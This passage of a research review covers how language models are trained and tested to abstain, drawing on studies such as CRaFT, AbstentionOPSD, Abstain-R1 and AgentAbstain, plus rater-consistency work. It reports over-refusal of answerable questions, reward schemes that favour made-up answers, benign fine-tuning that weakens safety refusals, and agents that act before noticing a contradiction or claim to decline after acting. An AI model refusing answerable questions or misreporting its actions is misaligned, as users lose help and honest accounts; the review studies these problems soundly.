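A model that abstains at random loses right and wrong answers in their original proportions, so it scores zero. CRaFT beat the simple labels on this score in all eight comparisons, most clearly on MMLU with Llama 3, where it scored 34.0 against 20.4. But in that comparison each wrong answer counts as much as two right ones, because the untrained model was right twice as often as it was wrong. CRaFT gave 10.6 fewer right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the simple labels did. If right and wrong answers counted equally, its advantage would shrink from 13.6 points to 1.4.

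Zhu and colleagues also tested the two remedies separately on Llama 2. On TriviaQA, selecting by certainty raised the score from 19.7 to 21.1, discarding the questions that improved in rehearsal raised it to 20.1, and doing both raised it to 23.3. On MMLU, selecting by certainty alone scored 13.0, slightly higher than the 12.5 from doing both. The evidence for static conflict is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for dynamic conflict. Every abstention training set contained four abstentions for each answer, which may have caused some of the over-refusal.

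### Generalisation and specificity

Abstention should spread to new questions that call for it and stop there. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, measure both with a test called SELECT. They arranged 394 harmless concepts in a hierarchy, taught models to decline questions about one concept at a time, and then asked about related ones. If a model has learned to decline questions about rivers, it should also decline questions about the Nile, but not about oceans or about bodies of water in general. They define

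generalisation = share of questions about narrower concepts that the model declines

specificity = share of questions about sibling and broader concepts that the model does not decline

A model that declines every question scores 100% on generalisation and 0% on specificity, while a model that never abstains scores the reverse.

Vasisht and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on demonstrations, most of which were ordinary answers to questions outside the forbidden topic. Average generalisation was about 79% and average specificity about 69%, so the models still declined nearly a third of the neighbouring questions they should have answered. Specificity was lower for narrower concepts, and averaged only 48% for combinations such as drinking alcohol in parks.

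Prompts produced less predictable results. With an instruction and six worked examples, the smallest Gemma model declined 98% of questions about narrower concepts but answered only 23% of the neighbouring questions. GPT-4o, given only an instruction, declined 69% of the questions about narrower concepts and answered 95% of the neighbouring ones.

SELECT tests whether a model abstains on forbidden topics, rather than on questions it can't answer. A developer can adapt its definitions by measuring generalisation on new questions that the model can't answer and specificity on similar questions that it can. Specificity will probably be harder to achieve in the adapted test, because the word "river" identifies a forbidden topic, but the wording of a trivia question may not show whether the model knows the answer.

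How far abstention spreads may also depend on how the model first learned the material. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models on two toy copying tasks, then taught them to refuse one. Models whose pretraining balanced the two tasks also temporarily refused the other task, while models with imbalanced pretraining did not.

A model trained to abstain can also fail to do so when the prompt doesn't tell it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Zhu and colleagues included such an instruction in both training and testing, so their results may not hold for users who type only a question.

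### How many abstaining examples a model needs

The best share of abstaining examples depends on the purpose. Vasisht and colleagues got the best results from fine-tuning with one abstention for every five ordinary answers, or one for every two when they also trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Their topics were easy to recognise, so few abstentions may have been enough.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a realistic training set of 64,000 examples. They estimated how strongly each example affected a model's abstention on 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They then ranked the examples by this estimate and replaced the responses in the 1,600 at one end (2.5% of the set) with abstentions. One of the original examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something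 you know", and the response confidently compared them.

The table shows the effect on OLMo 2 7B. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted.

| Rewritten examples | Recall | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 77% | 70% |
| 1,600 chosen at random | 50% | 73% | 70% |
| 1,600 predicted to encourage abstention | 60% | 71% | 70% |
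| 1,600 predicted to discourage abstention | 63% | 68% | 70% |

The choice of examples mattered much more than simply including 1,600 abstentions. But overall accuracy, which here means abstaining or answering as appropriate, did not improve, so the model's gains on unanswerable questions must have come with about as many new abstentions on answerable ones. The figures in the last row imply that needless abstentions roughly doubled, from about 11% to about 24% of answerable questions.

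Luo and colleagues also rewrote 1.25% and 5% of the training set, and the effect on recall generally grew with the share rewritten. Most of the gain was on questions with no known answer or a false premise, the kinds they had used to choose the examples. Recall improved much less on questions that left out necessary information, which is another reason to include training examples of that kind.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. A developer who finds demonstrations that encourage guessing may therefore do better to rewrite them than remove them.

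*AbstentionOPSD* reports a much larger effect from a single example. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and says that the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but never gives the initial rate. The researchers had a model attempt this problem 32 times in each of ten training steps. They trained it to imitate a frozen copy of itself whose prompt said to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not. At each word, training reduced the difference

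D = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to the next word v, and q(v) is the probability given by the copy with the instruction. D is zero if they agree. Nobody wrote a model answer, so this is not a demonstration in the usual sense.

The table shows how Qwen3 4B did on 744 test questions.

| Method | Correct on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Needless abstentions |
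|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Training on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Training on 672 unanswerable questions | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The mixed set also contained answerable questions. The model and its copy already agreed on those, so D was close to zero and the questions contributed little to training. The researchers regard this as dilution, but among the trained models, needless abstentions were least common when the set included answerable questions. A developer who worries more about over-refusal may prefer the mixed set.

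One example was enough because the model could already detect most cases of missing information. Qwen3 4B identified the problem in its written reasoning in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but still gave an unsupported answer in 43% of those. Training reduced that share to 4.5%. The method would help less when the model can't recall a birthday or is confidently wrong, because the copy of the model given the instruction would not detect the error either.

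The content of the example mattered little, as long as something was missing. Five short scenarios without mathematics raised correct handling of unanswerable questions to 77% on average, but also raised needless abstentions to 5.4%. Training for too many steps on one example can also lower accuracy. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 80% overall accuracy after four steps but fell back to 73% after ten.

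### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two nearly identical questions, only one of which can be answered. The answerable version of the payphone problem adds back the sentence that gives the rate and changes nothing else. Training on that version alone left abstention near its original level, so the missing rate, not the topic or the wording, had caused the change in abstention.

Including such pairs in the demonstrations teaches the model to look for the missing fact, as in the questions about medicine for a dog, rather than decline every question on the topic.

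Contrast pairs and static conflicts both give opposite labels to similar questions. They differ in whether the model has a usable clue for telling the questions apart. The text of the payphone problem shows whether the rate is given, but the text of the two Belize questions doesn't show which capital the model remembers. If the model also has no clear internal signal of what it remembers, adding more pairs like the Belize one will increase the conflict.

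Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, built near-identical pairs for a model that answers from a supplied text. For example, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a text about the theory developed in 1905, which is on the same topic but does not contain the answer. They then trained models with a two-stage method they call US-Tuning.

In the first stage, the model learns to label each pair of question and text "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". In the second, it trains on 300 answerable questions with added instructions, such as how long the reply should be or what tense it should use. GPT-4 wrote the answers and revised them until they followed every instruction. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

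| Training | Correct when the text was sufficient | Declined when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| First stage only | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then ordinary questions and answers | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Both stages of US-Tuning | 79.7% | 93.0% |

Contrast pairs alone did not prevent over-refusal. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 27 points after the first stage, though that stage taught the model only to classify and included no full answers. Ordinary question-answering training restored the answers but removed most of the abstention. Li and colleagues explain that the instruction to decline when the text is insufficient never applies to answerable questions, so the model learns to ignore it. The instructions added in US-Tuning do affect the answers, so the model learns to keep following instructions.

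Even with both stages, Llama 2 declined 19% of the answerable questions, up from 12% before training. Its share of right answers held steady because it made fewer mistakes on the questions it answered. The second stage also did not fully restore Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on answerable questions, which fell from 94% to 85%, although the model declined 80% of the unanswerable ones, up from 57%.

### Paired tests for agents

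Contrast pairs are also useful for testing. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) evaluates refusals on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, some of which contain invented concepts. On such a test, a model that declines every question gets only half of them right. Scoring each pair as a unit is stricter because the model must handle both versions correctly.

Liu and colleagues use pairs of tasks in AgentAbstain, their test of models that use software tools. A pair counts as right only if the agent acts on the sound version and abstains on the flawed one. One task asks for a briefing on a policy document approved in 2024. In the flawed version, the file gives the approval year as 2024 but the official registry lists 2025, so the agent should stop and report the contradiction. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability p gets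 a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired score of the 17 models, 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored within a tenth of a point of Gemini, but it did worse on the sound tasks and better on the flawed ones. Gemini handled 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the flawed ones correctly, while Claude handled 76.5% and 79.0%. If success on the two versions were unrelated, these rates would give paired scores of about 59% for Gemini and 60% for Claude, close to the actual ones. Whether a model solves the sound version of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stop on the flawed one. Newer models have appeared since this test.

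An agent can also abstain too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook it under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before they detected the contradiction. Such cases, in which an agent acts and then says it has declined, made up 2.6% of runs on flawed tasks. In another 18%, the agent took no harmful action but never said it was declining, which leaves the user unsure what happened. Demonstrations for agents therefore need to show when to stop and report a problem, as well as how to word the report.

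### Effects on safety refusals

Training a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer could make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It could also weaken safety refusals, as other fine-tuning often does. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tuned versions of seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on data for specific tasks mostly had little effect.

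The most direct evidence suggests that training a model to abstain doesn't make it refuse harmless requests, but the test was small. In AbstentionOPSD, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 4B refused rose from 93.8% to 98.4% after training on the payphone problem, and it still refused none of the harmless requests that resembled them. The test had only 64 requests of each kind, so the increase amounts to about three requests and could be chance. AbstentionOPSD also found that training on the payphone problem and training on safety refusals would change the model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.03), so learning to abstain on the payphone problem should barely affect safety refusals.

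This result comes from ten training steps on one problem about missing information. Thousands of written demonstrations that say "I can't answer that" might have a different effect, especially if safety refusals use similar words. Luo and colleagues kept safety language out of their abstaining responses, but they studied safety refusal in a separate experiment, so their results don't show whether training on one affects the other. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on harmful and harmless requests before and after training, and compare the change with that in a model fine-tuned on the same questions without abstentions. Otherwise the general effect of fine-tuning could hide the effect of the abstentions.

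### Asking an abstaining model for its best guess

Survey researchers have pressed people who say "don't know" for a best guess, and developers can do the same with a model. They can collect the questions the trained model declines and ask each one again in a new conversation, telling it to give the most likely answer, without permission to abstain. If the model still declines a question, developers should report that separately rather than drop the question, since dropping it could bias the result.

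Suppose a model declines 200 questions with four options each. Random guessing would get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. If the model gets 80 right, luck is a very unlikely explanation. The usual correction for guessing gives

40% − 60% / 3 = 20%

which is what a model would score if it knew 40 of the answers and guessed blindly at the other 160.

The same score could also come from a weak preference for the right option on all 200 questions. The probabilities the model gives its guesses help distinguish these cases. If about 40 guesses have a probability above 90% and nearly all of them are right, the model abstained on questions it could answer reliably. If most guesses have a probability of around 40%, the model had only a weak preference for its answers.

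Developers should also test the original model, before this training, on the 200 questions. If it gets 100 right and the trained model gets 80, training has probably damaged some of the model's knowledge as well as making it more cautious. More abstaining examples or better labels would not restore that knowledge.

Ling and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models that had chosen "Unknown" from a list, but they studied an option in the prompt, not the effect of training. Zhu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for trained models. Llama 3 got 66.8% of the MMLU questions right before training. After CRaFT, it got 53.3% right and declined about 37%. If its knowledge had not changed, it could have answered about 36% of the declined questions correctly (13.5 of the 37 percentage points), compared with 25% by chance. The same calculation for the simple labels gives 20%, which suggests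 no hidden knowledge.

But fine-tuning may have changed what the model could answer. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on right answers alone, its MMLU score rose to 69.5%. With that baseline, the estimates become 44% for CRaFT and 39% for the simple labels, so both models would have declined questions they could answer. On TriviaQA, training on right answers lowered the score from 66.8% to 55%. Depending on which baseline is better, Llama 3 could have answered between a quarter and a half of the trivia questions it declined after CRaFT. Random guesses are almost never right on open questions, so either estimate implies substantial over-refusal. Measuring how much would require asking the trained model to guess on the questions it declined.

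## What an abstaining answer should say

A model that declines a trivia question can often name the right answer when pressed, but a user can't tell from "I don't know" whether it could. An assistant can tell the user more when it abstains, and the people who write its demonstrations have to decide what it should say.

### Six forms of abstaining answer

- A bare abstention is "I don't know" with nothing added. It fits when the assistant has nothing useful to add.
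- A partial answer gives what the assistant does know and marks where its knowledge ends. It fits when that part is useful by itself.
- A best guess with stated confidence gives the likeliest answer and the chance that it is right. It fits when the user can check the guess or loses little if it is wrong.
- A clarifying question asks for something that only the user can supply. It fits when the assistant could answer once it had the reply.
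- A correction of a false premise points out that the question assumes something untrue. It fits when the assistant has good evidence against the assumption.
- A pointer directs the user to a place where the answer is likely to be.

A best guess is still a substantive answer, so it counts towards coverage. It belongs on the list because the assistant doesn't vouch for it.

### One birth date in all six forms

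Suppose a user asks when Edith Marlow was born. The model reliably recalls two people of that name (both invented for this example). One was a botanist, whose date of birth it also gives correctly, and the other was a potter who first exhibited in 1931. When asked repeatedly for the potter's year of birth, the model answers 1904 about four times in ten and various other years otherwise. The replies below assume the user means the potter, except for the clarifying question.

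| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare abstention | "I don't know when she was born." |
| Partial answer | "I don't know her date of birth, but she first exhibited in 1931, so it was probably before 1915." |
| Best guess | "My best guess is 1904, but there's only about a 40% chance that it's right." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the potter or the botanist?" |
| Correction, if the user asks for the day in 1925 | "1925 can't be right, because she was exhibiting by 1931. I don't know the real date." |
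| Pointer | "I don't know, but a museum that owns her work may have the date on file." |

A user who gets the bare abstention learns only that this assistant can't help. Its advantage as a demonstration is that it contains no facts, so it can't teach a model to assert facts it hasn't learned. But the same words would fit any question, which probably makes it easy for a model to reuse them on questions it could answer.

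The partial answer is enough for someone trying to date a vase. But by Schulman's argument, a model that has never come across the 1931 exhibition would learn to support its abstentions with plausible details.

If the answer gave 1904 as a best guess with 40% confidence, a genealogist could start with that year's registers, and someone engraving a plaque would know to check first. The 40% has to come from the model's own record of accuracy, as in Yang and colleagues' confidence demonstrations. If writers use their own hunches, or put the same figure in every example, the model will learn to give confidence figures unrelated to its accuracy.

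Asking which Marlow the user means is useful because the model can answer if it's the botanist. If the model knew neither date, asking would waste the user's time and suggest that an answer was coming. A model trained on examples of clarifying questions could learn to ask them instead of admitting ignorance. Contrast pairs help prevent this by including a version of each question in which the user has already said which Marlow they mean.

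A user who believes the 1925 date might repeat it elsewhere, so correcting it does more good than any other reply to that version of the question. Here too, contrast pairs can keep the model from learning to dispute whatever a user assumes.

Pointing the user to where the answer might be found takes one sentence and gives them a next step. But a demonstration that names a particular archive may teach the model to make up archives, much as the citation in LIMA could teach it to make up citations. Naming a kind of place to look is safer, unless the assistant has searched and found the source.

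In a good demonstration for this model, the assistant would combine these forms. It would admit that it doesn't know the potter's date of birth, add the limit implied by the exhibition, offer 1904 as a guess that is probably wrong, and suggest asking a museum. For a model that had never come across Marlow, the writer should keep only the admission and the suggestion to ask a museum.

### Training a model to name what is missing

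Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Abstain-R1, to abstain and then explain why when a question is clear but can't be answered from the information given. For example, a problem might ask how much faster a new varnish dries without giving either drying time.

Qwen2.5 3B Instruct was fine-tuned on about 4,600 demonstrations written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Each demonstration contains some reasoning followed by a final reply, so the model can work out what information is missing before it begins its reply. If the question is unanswerable, the reply has to decline explicitly and then either ask a useful question or identify the missing information.

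The next stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. About 70% of the questions were answerable. In addition to a point for correct formatting, replies received the following scores.

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
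| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

The model wrote five replies to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the five. If three replies to an unanswerable question invent an answer, one abstains without the right explanation and one abstains with it, the average score is 0.26. Training then slightly encourages the unexplained abstention and strongly encourages the explained one. Once three replies give the right explanation and the other two abstain without it, the average is 0.72, and training discourages the unexplained abstentions.

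Liang and colleagues tested the model on about 2,900 questions and removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
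| Demonstrations only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both, with no reward for explaining | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Both (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Both, without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Abstain-R1 explained its abstentions correctly more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which did so on 46.5% of unanswerable questions. But DeepSeek-R1 answered 78.6% of the answerable questions correctly.

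The demonstrations mainly affected the model's explanations. Without them, it declined almost as many unanswerable questions but rarely explained why correctly. The untrained model gave a right explanation only 0.6% of the time, and at that rate only about 3% of groups of five replies would contain one for training to reward. The reward for explaining made less difference, raising the share of warranted abstentions with the right explanation from 78% to 81%. The grader may have limited the effect. In a sample of 174 explanations, it rejected 94 that a stronger model accepted, while the reverse happened only twice.

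Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The last row of the table gives a stricter comparison, in which the same training without unanswerable questions brought accuracy to 67.5%. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points. The loss would have been larger without the penalty for needless abstentions. When the researchers removed it, the model declined 36% of the answerable questions.

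The scores also determine how doubtful a model should be before it abstains. Let p be the probability that a question is answerable, and q the probability that the model would then get it right. Answering earns pq on average. Abstaining with the right explanation earns (1 − p) − p, so it is the better choice when

p < 1 / (2 + q)

If q is 0.7, the model should abstain when p, the chance that the question is answerable, is below 37%. If the model can't explain the problem, abstaining scores only 0.3(1 − p) − p, and the threshold falls to 15%.

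This scoring wrongly encourages the model to guess Marlow's birth date when it doesn't know it. The question has an answer, so p is 1, and "I don't know" would lose a point while a made-up date would lose nothing. Abstain-R1 is correspondingly weak on specialist knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, it declined 45.5% of the unanswerable questions but also 38.9% of the answerable ones. The format of its demonstrations is still worth copying for questions where the model lacks the knowledge, but developers would need a different reward.

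One of the test questions also shows why declining isn't always the best response to a false premise. It asks whether bananas or oranges come from an apple tree. The other models answered "Apple", which Liang and colleagues count as a failure, while Abstain-R1 declined and explained that neither option was right. "Neither, apple trees produce apples" would serve a user better, and it doesn't need an "I don't know".

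### Certainty scales in surveys

In the graded-answer experiment YouGov published, Robert Vidigal of Vanderbilt University showed some respondents statements such as "Rishi Sunak is the current prime minister of the United Kingdom", which was true at the time. They could rate each one definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. Others answered multiple-choice questions and then rated how certain they were. A random half of each group also had a don't-know option.

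Vidigal expected the difference between women's and men's use of "don't know" to shrink when people could answer "probably", but it didn't. Over six questions in the graded format, women gave an average of 0.85 don't-know answers and men 0.56, a gap of 0.29. In the multiple-choice format, the averages were 0.65 and 0.45, a gap of 0.20. Judging by the significance tests, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

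In the graded format, men's knowledge scores averaged about 2.0 and women's about 1.2, with or without a don't-know option. In the multiple-choice format, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.18 when people could answer "don't know". The graded scores therefore depended less on who chose to abstain. YouGov reports that the graded format evaluates men's and women's knowledge similarly, but that is true only in the sense that the don't-know option did not affect the gap between their scores.

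The drop in looked-up answers was clearer. People left the survey window on an average of 0.37 questions in the graded format, 42% lower than the 0.64 in the other. Perhaps people feel less need to be certain when they can say "probably".

Both men and women chose "don't know" more often in the graded format, although the questions also differed in other ways. At least here, "probably" didn't replace "don't know", so an assistant that learns to give hedged guesses may still need to abstain when it has no basis for a guess.

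### How users react to doubt

An admission of doubt helps only if users notice it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's replies included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. They seem to have improved because they copied fewer of its mistakes, though they still copied some. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This favours demonstrations that use "I don't know" over ones that use "The date is unclear". "I don't know" is also more accurate when the date is on record and only the model lacks it.

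In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right, and that longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were right. A long explanation of a weak guess could therefore mislead users even if it includes a caveat. Every reply in these experiments included an answer, so the experiments don't show whether people who are told only "I don't know" look elsewhere or turn to a less cautious assistant.

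### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It ranked replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a hedged answer is better than no answer only if it is right.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved reply describes the most likely cause, mentions others and says when to see a doctor. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rules because it gives a diagnosis without qualification. In another example, a user asks for investment advice. A reply that only declines breaks the rules, while the approved reply declines but adds general information and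 offers to look up analysts' reports. In both cases the assistant holds back because a professional should advise the user, not because it lacks a fact, but the approved replies have the same structure as a good partial answer.

In August, OpenAI updated the document to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version, dated October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

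Under the current version, models should also seek clarification when they need it and cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This suggests that the assistant would do better to give the botanist's date of birth and add that it doesn't know the potter's than to ask which Marlow the user means.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which sets out its expectations for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. It also asks Claude not to be deliberately vague, notes that an explicit refusal to answer need not be vague, and lists needless caveats as a fault of overcautious assistants. Both companies therefore want assistants to express doubt when they are unsure, and only then.

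Models don't always follow such documents. In tests that OpenAI ran before the October rewrite, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time. That figure covers the whole document, not just its rules on uncertainty.

### When every answer is hedged

If a model adds "but I could be wrong" to every answer, critics can fairly call this abstention in disguise. The caveat excuses any mistake, and the user still has to check everything, as if the model had not answered. Demonstrations that always include a caveat would teach this habit.

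The objection is right that a caveat on every answer carries no information. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it hedges every answer, a hedged answer has a 70% chance of being right, which is what the user would have assumed without the hedge. Now suppose it states 60 answers plainly, of which 57 are right, and hedges the other 40, of which 13 are right. The plain answers are right 95% of the time, and the hedged ones only about a third of the time. The model's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the user can tell from the caveats which answers to check.

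A specific answer with a useless caveat still differs from an abstention. "1904, but I could be wrong" gives the user a year to look up, which "I don't know" does not. If the answer is vague as well, it is closer to a disguised abstention. "She was probably born in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century" sounds like a partial answer, but anyone who knew that Marlow was exhibiting in 1931 could have worked it out.

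Developers can find empty caveats by comparing the accuracy of answers with and without a hedge. Wu and colleagues' models would do badly on this check, since they flagged false claims hardly more reliably than chance. To find vague answers, developers can ask whether a reply rules out anything the user might have believed.

Evaluators also need to decide how to count hedged answers. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a serious caveat as an abstention, which suits a test of unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, the same rule would give a model that hedges every answer a coverage of zero, even though it answered every question. Counting hedged answers as plain answers would treat an honest 40% guess the same as a confident fabrication. Reporting hedged answers separately, with their accuracy, avoids both problems.

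## Don't-know options for the people who write and rate examples

The people who write an assistant's demonstrations or rate its replies sometimes don't know the answer, and many of the forms they fill in have no place to say so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the ratings to train the model that grades the assistant's replies. An invented answer or a meaningless rating can therefore affect what the assistant learns.

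### How labelling resembles a survey

A labelling task looks much like a web survey, in that the labeller reads a prompt and picks an answer from a list. Eckman and colleagues note that the task can be factual, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle, or a matter of opinion, such as which of two replies is more helpful. They expect labellers to take the same shortcuts as survey respondents.

Labelling differs from answering a survey in several ways. Respondents answer a limited number of varied questions, usually about themselves, while labellers usually judge something else and may judge similar items for hours. A pollster wants to estimate what share of a population holds a view, but a developer wants a model to learn a pattern that applies to new cases. Random errors may partly cancel out in both kinds of data, but invented answers in demonstrations don't, because they all teach the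 model to answer without knowing.

### Experiments with a way out

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports a split-ballot experiment on labellers. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,007 people recruited online labelled the same 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers used three versions of the questions, each with and without a don't-know option. Fewer than 3% chose the option, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

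The second result follows almost automatically from the first, because if 3% of answers become "don't know" and the rest stay the same, no label's share can move by more than about three points. The experiment suggests that labellers didn't use the option to avoid work. But almost anyone can form a view on whether a tweet is offensive, whereas a writer may have no idea when a lighthouse opened.

Other features of the form had larger effects. Labellers marked 41% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, 47% when the hate speech question came first on its own screen, and 39% when it came second. They marked moderately severe tweets as hate speech 51% of the time when these followed milder tweets, but 33% when they followed more hateful ones.

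Such effects carry over to models. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets using five layouts of the same questions. The share labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, depending on the layout. Models trained on the five sets of labels differed by up to three percentage points in how accurately they detected offensive language.

In *CrossRE* (Bassignana and Plank, 2022), a linguist labelled 18,608 relations between names and terms, such as a person founding a company, in six kinds of text. The linguist could tick an "uncertainty" box but still had to give a label. The linguist ticked it for 9.6% of the relations in texts about artificial intelligence, 4.1% in natural science and 0.6% in the other four kinds combined. Eckman and colleagues report that the model also performed poorly on the kinds of text where the box was ticked often.

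The flags were therefore useful for finding difficult material, but they don't show that people would use a skip option responsibly. Ticking the box saved no work, so a lazy labeller had no reason to tick it. The link between the flags and the model's errors may exist because technical text is hard for both people and models, or because the linguist labelled that text less accurately, which would lower the model's score even when its answers were right.

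### Ratings with no preference behind them

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies Converse's idea of nonattitudes to people who rate AI replies and distinguishes four types of response.

| Type | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude | Ratings of the same item vary widely, with no plausible reason | Exclude it or give it less weight |
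| Constructed preference | Ratings change with the wording | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | High ratings for obvious failures | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Ratings stay stable across time and wording | Use it for training |

They propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing ratings of items that involve the same value. For a rater who sees n repeated items,

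consistency over time = repeated items rated the same both times / n

On a 100-point scale, two ratings can count as "the same" if they are within 15 points of each other. None of these checks can detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, because that rater is consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot replies, where the same person had given identical replies ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as nonattitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. These figures don't show how common nonattitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also based the classifications partly on their own view of whether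 anyone could have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as nonattitudes.

To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for those two prompts were 80 and 65, which suggests that many raters may have seen a real difference. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of inconsistency, because its average scores were almost equal but 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

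### How filtering changed the harm judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change the majority's judgement of each prompt. Nobody had rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so they used an indirect measure:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed.
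2. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores.
3. They divided this by the average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.
4. They split the raters at the median ratio.
5. They repeatedly drew panels of five from all raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

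They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority judgement for 18.6% of prompts. That figure appears to add two separate results. Of the 150 prompts, 17 flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half, for a total of 28, or 18.7%. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

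Even that figure should be compared with the effect of dropping a random half of the raters, which would also flip some judgements. Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64% from the middle three of eleven harm levels, so a small change in the average could often reverse the majority.

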